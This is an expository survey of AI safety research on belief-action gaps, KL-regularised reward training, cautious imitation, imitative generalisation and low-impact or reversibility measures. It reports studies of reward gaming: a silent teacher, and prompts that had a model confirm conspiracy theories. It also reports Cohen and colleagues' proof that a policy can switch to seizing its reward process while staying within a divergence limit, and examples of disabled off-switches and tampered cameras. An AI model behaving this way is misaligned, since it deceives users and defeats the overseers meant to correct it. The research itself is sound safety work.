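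Harmful actions can come from wrong beliefs, bad goals, or a failure to use correct beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tried to separate these causes in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model moved through a grid drawn in text characters, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

They trained *probes*, small programs that read facts from a model's internal activity, to find where the model represented itself as being and whether it represented itself as having the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each position. The *belief–action gap* is the difference in expected value, given those beliefs and values, between the best action and the action the model took. For example, an agent that thinks *p* is 0.6 expects 0.6 a round from lever A and 0.4 from lever B. If it pulls B,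 the gap is 0.2.

Before the model did any reasoning, the probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in positions they hadn't been trained on. Yet the gap averaged 0.467 across 3,194 decisions. After the model reasoned in writing, the gap fell to 0.268, although the probes became less accurate. It was still 0.288 when Okcu and colleagues counted only the decisions where every probe was right. In three examples, the model chose a direction that it had correctly reported was blocked by a wall.

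The gap is a rough measure. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new positions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Okcu and colleagues also say their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure. Nothing in the grid was fatal, and the model lost only a move by walking into a wall.

Editing the model's internal activity had little effect on its decisions, but replacing part of its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision made its actions follow the new text. This suggests that changing what an agent writes before it acts may be a practical way to narrow the gap.

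### Looking for reasons not to act

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, did this in November 2026. They argue that an agent that looks only for evidence that its plan is right can easily miss a mistake. For instance, an agent that has to split a dinner bill might confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message from a guest who cancelled. Their method, BLACKSWAN, adds three stages before any action that would change something:

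1. The agent predicts what the action will achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, without gathering any new information. Fixing the list at this point stops the agent from raising only the doubts it can easily dismiss.
3. It checks each item using what it has already seen or actions that only read information. If it confirms any of its suspicions, it drops the action and drafts another.

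AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent runs errands across nine simulated applications, such as email and payments. On its harder set of 417 tasks, BLACKSWAN with the model Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 84.7% with the model's reasoning mode on, compared with 69.8% for the best rival method. With reasoning off, it succeeded on 81.5%, compared with 56.3%. BLACKSWAN without reasoning also beat every rival that used it, so the direction of the search seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning.

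These figures measure how many tasks the agent completed correctly, and only some of the mistakes it avoided would have been irreversible. The method lets an action go ahead if the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. This is sensible for a doubt such as "the network might fail". But an agent that suspects lever B is a trap can only find out by pulling it, so under this method it would pull B. The list also leaves out any danger that doesn't occur to the model.

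### Why an imitator has to keep an open mind

Better models will probably narrow the gap between belief and action. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit that better prediction would not remove. The limit applies to training after pretraining, in which developers reward a model for good results. Because rewards never capture exactly what people want, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, the *base model*. They hope a model that stays close to an imitation of people won't do anything those people wouldn't do.

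The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which we can count in bits. If the base model takes an action once in 1,024 times and the rewarded model always takes it, that action adds 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The bits add up over successive actions. If the rewarded model takes an action that the base model never would, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules that action out.

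The base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose trusted people never pull lever B, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives B a 1% chance. An agent that pulls B 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

In the robot-hand experiment described earlier, neural networks that copied experts were far too certain in unfamiliar states. An ideal imitator is instead uncertain about what people would do in a situation without precedent, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take.

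Cohen and colleagues model this ideal imitator as a Bayesian predictor with the universal prior, which favours short programs. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that describes how the trusted people act.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever brings near-maximal reward.
3. The variant needs extra code to describe the event, the goal and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small fixed amount for planning. If the extra code is *n* bits long, the variant starts with at least 2^−*n* times the weight of the original program.
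4. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change.
5. When the event happens, variants of this kind hold at least 2^−*n* of the imitator's total weight. An agent that now starts pursuing near-maximal reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most *n* bits in total, however long it continues.

Suppose *n* is 200. The proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^60 chance that the imitator would make this switch on its own, so nobody would expect to see it. But training with rewards can find the switch and make it certain while adding at most 200 bits of divergence. Over a lifetime of a million actions, that is at most 0.0002 bits per action, which a developer who looked only at the average would barely notice. The agent can also imitate people perfectly until the event happens, which uses none of its divergence allowance.

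The theorem shows that such behaviour fits within the limit, but does not show that training will produce it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a capable agent could secure its reward by taking control of the process that delivers it and preventing people from interfering.

Other measures of distance can be worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. A limit of 1% would let the agent move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if a perfect copy of the trusted people would never take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this kind of limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely.

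### Why more data barely helps

The limit in the theorem doesn't depend on the amount of data, so more recordings of trusted people don't loosen it, even though they should make the imitator more accurate. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in the second month of someone's life with the simplest new event of the past month. Part of the reason for the slow growth is that reaching a particular step number is itself an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers, such as one trillion,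 have short descriptions. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is now far behind the leading ones. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1, set by a small program that rated how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's total divergence from the base model over a conversation was limited to either 14 or 29 bits.

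With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also changed the spacing between turns, which fit more of these replies into the conversation. It used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With the smaller allowance, the teacher fell silent only some of the time.

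The smaller allowance lets the agent always do something that the base model would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who is talking to them. The agent therefore stayed close to the base model's imitation of people while moving much further from real people. When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total allowance the same, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token had halved.

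The experiment shows that a limit on divergence can fail in the way the proof describes, but it supports only part of the theory. The teacher fell silent because silence is a simple pattern that happened to earn high reward. This doesn't confirm the theoretical claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. The result was also harmless, and the base model was a real neural network instead of the ideal imitator in the theorem.

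### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a more cautious imitator that Cohen and two co-authors designed earlier. The imitator keeps a set of credible hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the remainder.

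Suppose three hypotheses about a person at the levers are equally credible:

| | Probability of pulling A | Probability of pulling B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 97% | 3% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| Cautious imitator (lowest) | 90% | 0% |

The cautious imitator pulls A 90% of the time and asks for help the other 10%. An agent that always pulls B would incur a penalty of about 4.5 bits a round with the ordinary imitator as its base model, and an infinite penalty with the cautious imitator.

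If the true description of the person is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent that stays within a given limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the ordinary method as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and theirs as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The probability of asking for help approaches zero over time, as it does for the agents that consult an advisor.

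To choose how many hypotheses to keep, designers need to know roughly how much weight the prior gives to the true hypothesis. If they overestimate this weight, the set may leave out the true hypothesis, and if they underestimate it, the agent asks for help more often than it needs to. SafeOpt's users have a similar difficulty choosing *B*.

Nobody can run the cautious imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. One possibility is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same credible hypothesis. They also accept that staying so close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable agent achieves.

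The guarantee covers only actions that the trusted person would never take. Ordinary pretraining data doesn't meet this condition, because its writers include fraudsters and arsonists, and a faithful imitator would sometimes commit fraud or arson. Developers would need data from people they trust to avoid a particular harm. Even careful people can't be trusted to avoid a danger they know nothing about. If every credible hypothesis implies that the person would willingly pull a lever they don't know is dangerous, the cautious imitator will pull it too, without asking for help.

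## Asking people to judge hypotheses instead of actions

People who would unknowingly pull a dangerous lever might hold back if they could first study every record of what levers have done. But nobody can read billions of records, and a computer that processes them may draw odd conclusions. In 2020 Christiano, who had earlier argued that agents inside the universal prior could manipulate it, proposed having a computer search for explanations of the records and having people judge how plausible each one is.

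### What a network assumes when the data leaves a choice

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, uses dog breeds to explain the problem in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Suppose every husky in a neural network's training photos stands on snow. The network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules label every training photo correctly, so more photos of the same kind would not show which rule is right.

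A network has no written prior, but its design and training procedure make it more likely to learn some rules than others, which has much the same effect. It may well learn the rule that snow indicates a husky, and then mislabel a husky on grass. A person who had never heard of huskies but knew roughly what dogs are would reject that rule at once.

Christiano claims that, in general, a network's built-in preferences depend on technical accidents, such as which solution training finds most easily, and that none of these preferences comes close to what a thoughtful person would believe after absorbing the same data. With dog photos this only causes errors, but he sees two ways it could become a safety problem.

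One problem concerns questions whose answers people can't check. A model that reports what it knows and a model that gives whatever answer will look best to its trainers can behave identically in training. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical essay from 2022, explains that the second model may be simpler because it only has to deal with things people can verify. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the data can even favour the second model, because if the trainers mark some answers wrongly, the honest model loses points on those questions and the other doesn't.

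The other problem resembles the argument about the universal prior. If the network starts with poor preferences among hypotheses, training may produce a better reasoner inside it. That reasoner might predict well only because doing so serves some other goal, and pursue that goal once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice but thought it a huge obstacle in theory. He proposed starting with a prior so good that no reasoner inside the system could improve on it.

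### Learning the prior

If there were little data, a person could simply read it all and then make predictions. Christiano's scheme, which he called *learning the prior* and Barnes later called *imitative generalisation*, tries to get the same result when there is far too much to read:

1. The computer proposes *z*, a written body of hypotheses. For the dogs, *z* would be a guide to recognising each breed.
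2. People judge how plausible *z* is before looking at the data. They would probably compare two versions, which is easier than stating a probability.
3. People take *z* as true and look at known cases one at a time, judging how probable the known answer is.
4. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so the computer can score *z* on cases that no person has looked at.
5. The computer revises *z* to raise its score, while people judge some of the new versions to keep the imitations accurate.
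6. People use the best *z* to answer a random sample of the new cases. Another model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

If *x* is a case, such as a photo, and *y* is its known answer, then

score of *z* = log Prior(*z*) + the sum, over all known cases, of log P(*y* given *x* and *z*)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the score ranks the versions of *z* as Bayes' rule would for a person who had read everything. The networks only have to imitate judgments about cases like those they trained on, and people generalize from old cases to new ones.

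The same formula can give a probability for a lever nobody has pulled. Suppose there are records of 1,000 levers, 100 of which were traps. Every trap had a mains cable and a blue handle, and no safe lever had either. Lever C has a mains cable and a white handle. The computer finds two explanations for the traps, the cable and the handle. People who use either one give each recorded outcome a probability of 95%. They give the cable explanation a prior probability of one in a thousand and the handle explanation one in a million.

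| Explanation (*z*) | Log of prior | Fit to the 1,000 records | Score | Chance that C is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers with mains cables are traps | −6.9 | −51.3 | −58.2 | 95% |
| Levers with blue handles are traps | −13.8 | −51.3 | −65.1 | 5% |

The cable explanation scores higher, so an agent that adopts its estimate keeps pulling lever A. If C gives as much reward as B does in a safe world, an agent that adopts the handle explanation would pull C. The difference comes entirely from people's knowledge that electricity, unlike handle colour, can kill.

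Choosing a single *z* would be dangerous if *z* could hold only one hypothesis. If *p* is 0.1, the safe world is more likely, and an agent that kept only that hypothesis would ignore the possibility of a trap. Christiano therefore wanted *z* to state probabilities, such as "one lever in ten of this type is a trap". According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the scheme as its proponents describe it is hard to interpret as anything but a search for the single most probable explanation.

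### When the explanation is too long to read

People with a few pages of notes won't predict as well as an expert with years of practice or a network trained directly on the data. Christiano therefore imagined *z* as something like a library that people would consult with help from AI. In a *debate*, for example, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge and quote only the relevant passages. That could work for step 3, since a person labelling one photo needs only the pages about similar dogs.

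Step 2 is harder because it concerns the whole library. If *z* contains 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004% when they are independent and 99% when they all restate the same fact. People therefore need to know how the statements depend on each other to judge *z*.

Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined this problem in 2022. Irving's example is a series of sentences that changes gradually from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the two ends are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide the series into independent groups.

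One hope is that people could judge the statements in pairs and calculate the rest. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why this can fail. Consider the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each has a probability of 1/2. The probability that any two are both true is 1/4, and so is the probability that all three are. If we replace the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate probabilities for pairs in support of an impossible *z*. Irving and Shah thought the next step was to work out when such shortcuts fail and how large a safety margin they need.

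Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes suggests that *z* could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts. People could reject a network whose husky detector responded only to a part labelled "snow". If someone labelled a boat detector "pointy ears", people who relied on the label would misidentify dogs and the score would fall. But a snow detector labelled "husky" would still score well on the training photos, so people would have to notice that the network's structure doesn't fit its labels.

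Christiano came to think that *z* would have to look much like the network itself, and Irving thought so too. People would then have to understand a large network well enough to judge it, so the scheme would depend on *interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a network do. That makes it a less distinct solution than it first seemed.

### Explanations that score well without explaining

A *z* consisting only of the instruction "copy the answers of this large network" would do very well on the known cases, but people would again be trusting a network they don't understand. On AXRP, Barnes said that people have to rate such a *z* low enough on plausibility that any version revealing some of the network's reasoning beats it. She found this doable in principle but very confusing in practice.

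The search also rewards persuasive text. For example, *z* might describe the cables correctly and then add that they are harmless in newer levers. No record of an old lever could contradict this, so the scheme would depend on people noticing that the claim has no support. Debate could help, since an opposing model would be rewarded for pointing this out.

One reader asked whether it would be simpler to train a model to predict well and penalise it when its explanations sound fishy. Barnes replied that the explanations might then have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions. In her scheme, people must make the predictions themselves using *z*, which rules out explanations that play no part in the predictions but not ones that manipulate their readers.

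The model that imitates people's final answers could also fail on its own. A commenter imagined a model that trains on *N* answers and then gives 10*N* more. If each answer has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his scheme ensures only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He argued that the scheme is still progress, because without it the trainers wouldn't know which answers were good.

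### People's own blind spots

The reader who asked about penalising fishy explanations also objected that people are bad at judging how likely even simple statements are, and said this is the main reason we need science. Barnes answered that science mostly supplies more data, and scientists still rely on a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit it. She also argued that the best available prior is that of a person with AI assistance, who could adopt the network's preferences if they trusted those more than their own.

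That reply is good when people know the limits of their judgment, and data can sometimes correct them when they don't. Suppose people assign a prior of one in a million to a true explanation and one in ten to a false one. If each observation is twice as probable under the true explanation, that explanation becomes the more probable one after 17 observations. But there are no observations of lever C, and people who had never heard of electricity might find handle colours just as plausible a cause of death as cables, in which case the winning *z* would depend on chance.

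### What researchers have built since

Barnes described imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told AXRP that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. Christiano's next research group, ARC, turned to a related problem, *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show, where some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine during a catastrophe. The model may represent the tampering internally, and ARC asks how to train it to report this. Such training would give people access to the network's knowledge without rewriting all of it as *z*.

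Researchers have built parts of the scheme, or something similar. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a program that considers hypotheses in ordinary language and tunes its prior over them to match human judgments. The people it learns from never have to write down a hypothesis. This shows that a program can learn a prior from people on small tasks where their answers are easy to collect.

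*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of readable learning. Developers usually train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, which are hard to interpret. Biddulph and colleagues instead had one model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to earn more reward, using three tasks with flawed scoring that each rewarded some kind of cheating.

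In one task, the scoring rewarded agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. The resulting instructions plainly told the model to check how trusting the user was and to confirm a trusting user's conspiracy theory. Across the three tasks, instructions that caused frequent cheating usually described it, more reliably than the written reasoning of models with ordinary training did. Deleting the lines that described the cheating reduced it and improved performance on the real task.

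The experiments had limits that also matter for *z*. On two of the three tasks, no instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. Harmless-looking phrases left after the editing sometimes still caused some cheating. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws the same distinction between a readable text and the behaviour it produces. In the experiments, people did not judge how plausible the instructions were, so the readable text was tested without the human prior. In June 2026, a commenter who noticed the resemblance to imitative generalisation knew of no experiments on the proposal itself.

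### Short descriptions in human language

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a prior that doesn't require anyone to rate each hypothesis. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post from early 2024 or shortly before, he gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^−*L*, where *L* is the length of its description in bits. The universal prior over programs has the same form, but Bengio wants the AI's hypotheses to translate into human language and back with as little loss as possible.

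This favours ideas that people already have. A reference to one of 64 million entries in an encyclopedia takes 26 bits, whereas a new theory that takes 1,000 bits to spell out starts with far less weight. A new theory built from existing concepts falls in between. Bengio expects the data to eliminate bad human theories, such as conspiracy theories, even if their descriptions are short.

Bengio wants to keep every plausible hypothesis, so that an AI can refuse an action if any of them predicts serious harm. Including a false hypothesis usually makes the AI too cautious, but omitting a true one could be fatal. He argues that an AI that has read all human theories would miss only hypotheses that people also miss. He assumes that the hypotheses include the correct one, or at least the best one a person could assemble from pieces of theories that people have expressed.

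That premise is less demanding than it may sound. In 1890 nobody knew about X-rays, but people knew about invisible light and sunburn, so they could have described an invisible ray that burns the skin. The harder problem is how much weight the prior would give such a combination of familiar ideas. If describing the danger takes 100 bits more than describing a harmless alternative, the danger starts with odds of about one in 10^30. In the two-lever example, no evidence would shift those odds before the first pull of B.

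Someone also still has to choose the language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, calls this choice an important question. Using human language rules out contrived choices such as Leike and Hutter's rigged computers, but the prior then comes from human culture.

In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released a newer version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a way to make honest predictions without giving the AI goals of its own. The paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a predictor meant to approximate a posterior over statements in natural and artificial languages. It separates theorems from claims that rest on experience and informal argument, and acknowledges that the trained predictor will never represent a fully consistent set of probabilities.

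## Whether naming a catastrophe requires knowing human values

A danger prior contains two kinds of belief. A *forecast* is the probability that an action leads to some state, and a *verdict* is the judgment that this state is a catastrophe. In the two-lever example, *p* is a forecast, and the verdict is that earning 0 a round forever counts as ruin. We can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone, as the example of the worker who refused a shortcut showed.

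Data improves predictions of what will happen much more readily than judgments about whether it is good or bad. The online essay *value laden* uses the example of poison. A program that studies enough biology can learn what any substance does to the body, but not that the effect is unwelcome, and people disagree about whether vodka is a poison. The definition of a trap also depends on a value judgment, because the value lost in a trap is measured by somebody's standard.

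If judging whether an outcome is catastrophic always requires a complete account of human values, designers can't write a danger prior until they have one. Several researchers have therefore tried to define harm, or something close to it, in terms of what can still happen after an action.

### Measuring what an action rules out

Take again the robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

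total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The *baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Walking round the vase takes only a few extra steps, so a modest penalty is enough to protect it. A robot that has to make an omelette can't avoid breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

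Their measure of deviation is *relative reachability*:

deviation = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the present state, 0)

In the simplest version, a state's reachability is 1 if the agent could still get there and 0 if it couldn't. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one. A cruder test, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum penalty.

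In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) count goals instead of states. The designer supplies auxiliary goals, which may be unrelated to the task. A goal's *attainable utility* is how well the agent could achieve it from now on.

penalty = λ × (sum over the auxiliary goals of |attainable utility after the action − attainable utility after doing nothing|) ÷ (sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing)

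The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

An older proposal compares whole futures. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its task, *R* is its impact and μ sets the strength of the penalty. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Then

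*R* = the largest value, over all combinations of these quantities, of |P(combination if the AI is on) − P(combination if the AI is off)|

They expect that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

### A vase and a carton of milk

Suppose a kitchen contains a family heirloom vase and a carton of milk for people to drink. The vase is either intact or broken and the carton is either full or empty, so the kitchen has four possible states. Nobody can mend the vase or refill the carton.

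At the start, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the deviation is 2/4. If it uses up the milk, it can no longer reach the two with a full carton, so the deviation is also 2/4. Each of the other measures also gives the two acts equal scores. The table leaves out the strength settings β, λ and μ.

| Measure | Breaking the vase | Using up the milk |
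|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, with one goal of keeping the vase and one of keeping the milk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low impact, with the vase and the milk as the measured quantities | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, if the vase can stand in ten places | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, if the carton has ten levels of fullness | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The last two rows describe the same kitchen in more detail. Breaking the vase is the worse act when the description includes ten places for the vase, and drinking the milk is worse when it includes ten levels of milk. The designer therefore implicitly judges which act is worse by choosing how to describe the kitchen.

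Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others and suggest adding weights that the agent could learn from human feedback. If the vase goal in the second row had a weight of 0.9 and the milk goal 0.1, the penalties would be 0.9 and 0.1. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has told the agent that the vase matters more.

### Software actions that nobody can undo

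Developers of software agents often ask whether an action can be undone instead of judging whether its outcome would be catastrophic. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the previous state. Sending an email is *compensable*, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Settling a payment is irreversible. If an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with a user's new instruction, it cannot fully carry out that instruction, however well it plans.

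Whether an action can be undone is a fact about the action, whatever anyone values. But the boundaries between the classes are less objective. An action is compensable if the result of the correction is "acceptable" and irreversible if the cost of compensation is "prohibitive", and someone has to decide what counts as acceptable or prohibitive.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a more detailed scheme in November 2026. It has five classes, from R0 to R4, and covers 536 tools that agents can use. An exact reversal has three requirements:

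- a full record of the earlier state
- permission to restore it without anyone else's help
- no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change.

Any action that the scheme doesn't recognise gets R4, the most serious class, so the default is caution.

To test this, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs in which agents used simulated tools, some of them under attack. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A checkpoint based on their classes that also tracked what the agent had already read would have required approval before all 29. A rule that requires approval only before an agent changes something would have caught 18. The difference came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

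The same checkpoint would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 per run. A reversibility test can therefore show where an agent should pause, but a person still has to say which of the actions are harmful.

People may not agree on what can be undone. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Of the resulting ratings, 75 matched the published ones and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change. This was not an independent check, but it suggests that the technical question of what can be undone also requires a good deal of judgment.

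Reversibility also differs from severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress. Their scheme puts any message deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, so a birthday greeting gets the same class as a leaked medical record. Other schemes also account for severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions by both reversibility and consequence, in twelve classes. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an action is and lowers the score of a compensable action by a *loss weight*, so one with a loss weight of 0.3 and no other deduction scores 0.7. Someone has to choose that weight, and the choice is a value judgment.

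### Trivial losses and reversible harms

A definition of catastrophe based on what an action rules out can count harmless changes as serious and miss harms that leave every option open.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that every action changes the world irreversibly, if only by moving particles, and that they really want "no important impact". The essay *low impact* explains that if every influence counted, all actions would have the same maximum impact, so the penalty would never affect the agent's choice.

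Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only effects that someone could predict. Suppose an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this swings a close election. They call this low impact, because any small change could have done the same. *Low Impact* raises the worry that such a rule might let an agent release a poison as long as nobody could predict who would be hurt.

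Ordinary activities also use up options. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents penalized for any loss of options relative to the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. Comparing with what would have happened without the agent fixes this, but it can miss damage the agent does. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

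Two agents can also hide each other's impact. Suppose each would take over the task if the other stopped. Each then calculates that its own actions make almost no difference, although the two agents together may change a great deal.

Reversible harms are the more serious gap. If an agent locks a hospital's patient records overnight and restores them intact in the morning, some patients may have gone without treatment. Someone who suffers severe pain for a month and then recovers fully may have the same options as before. An auxiliary goal of avoiding pain would cover this harm, but the designer would have to think of including it.

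Critics of these measures also worry about gradual disasters. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody understands enough to take back control. At each step, people could still reverse the latest handover, so no single action would look like the catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky: importance depends on values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that factual knowledge alone can't determine which changes matter. On his page about low impact, he calls the words "bad" and "important" *value-laden*, meaning that an agent can't apply them reliably without a lot of information about human goals.

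*value laden* gives the example of a cancer drug that changes a patient's blood chemistry. A 5% rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone is probably unimportant, but most people would call a 5% rise in serotonin important if it noticeably changed the patient's emotions. To tell which change matters, an AI that could predict both perfectly would still need to know that people care about their emotions.

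The difficulty also affects changes people want. A cancer cure lowers the death rate, which is a large impact. *low impact* points out that an agent told to minimise impact might therefore kill enough people to return the death rate to its previous level. The designer could exempt the consequences of a successful cure, but this would also exempt those of a cure that replicates itself and consumes the biosphere. To tell the two cures apart, the agent has to know which consequences people would accept.

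Yudkowsky suggests that an agent may not need to know every human value, because "any impact" may be a simpler concept than "bad impact", just as "every possible book" is easier to specify than one particular book. The agent could learn what counts as an impact, keep its own impact as small as possible and ask people about the impacts that remain. Nobody has yet found a definition of "any impact" that avoids the problems above.

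In a discussion of *Low impact*, a critic proposed that the agent instead predict which changes people would call problematic. It wouldn't need to understand importance perfectly. If it could recognise only that a change was big, and 1% of big changes were important, it could give each big change a 1% chance of being important and ask about those that seemed risky enough.

Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten people who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can examine 440 items. If the agent ranks the catastrophic act 1,000th on its list of concerns, nobody checks it that day. How strong this reply is depends on how well the agent ranks its concerns and whether it can wait for people to check more of them.

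Krakovna has moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, she said that a useful measure of impact probably can't be independent of human values, and credited Rohin Shah with the point. In an example from Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special in some way. Krakovna thought this dependence mattered less than it seems, because designers can put some information about preferences into the description of the world or the weights.

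### Turner: loss of options is nearly value-free

Turner and colleagues accept that they don't know the correct goal, and argue that they don't need to. Actions that damage the ability to pursue one goal often damage the ability to pursue many others. Spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment prevents the factory from making many products. If an agent protects its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals, it will often also protect its ability to pursue the one people would have chosen.

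In tests on five small grid worlds, the full method produced the best possible outcome every time. The agent moved a crate without wedging it in a corner, avoided bumping into a person and left its own off-switch alone. An ordinary learning agent failed those three tests. In a simpler version, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, so protecting some goals apparently helps to protect others.

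But even in these small worlds, the designers wanted an irreversible change. Finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. When λ was above 1, the simpler agent never finished. Designers might lower λ gradually until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

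*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to say which outcomes are undesirable. A limit on the long-run rate also offers little protection if a single outcome can be fatal.

Defenders of the option-based view argue that catastrophes are mostly events that harm almost everyone affected, whatever their goals. An asteroid striking the Earth would harm almost any creature living there, whereas the loss of a single pebble matters only to someone who collects pebbles. A reader commenting on *Human values are complicated and fragile* replies that even an asteroid strike is not catastrophic by every measure that people care about. This is true, but it does little to weaken the claim that the strike would set back most goals.

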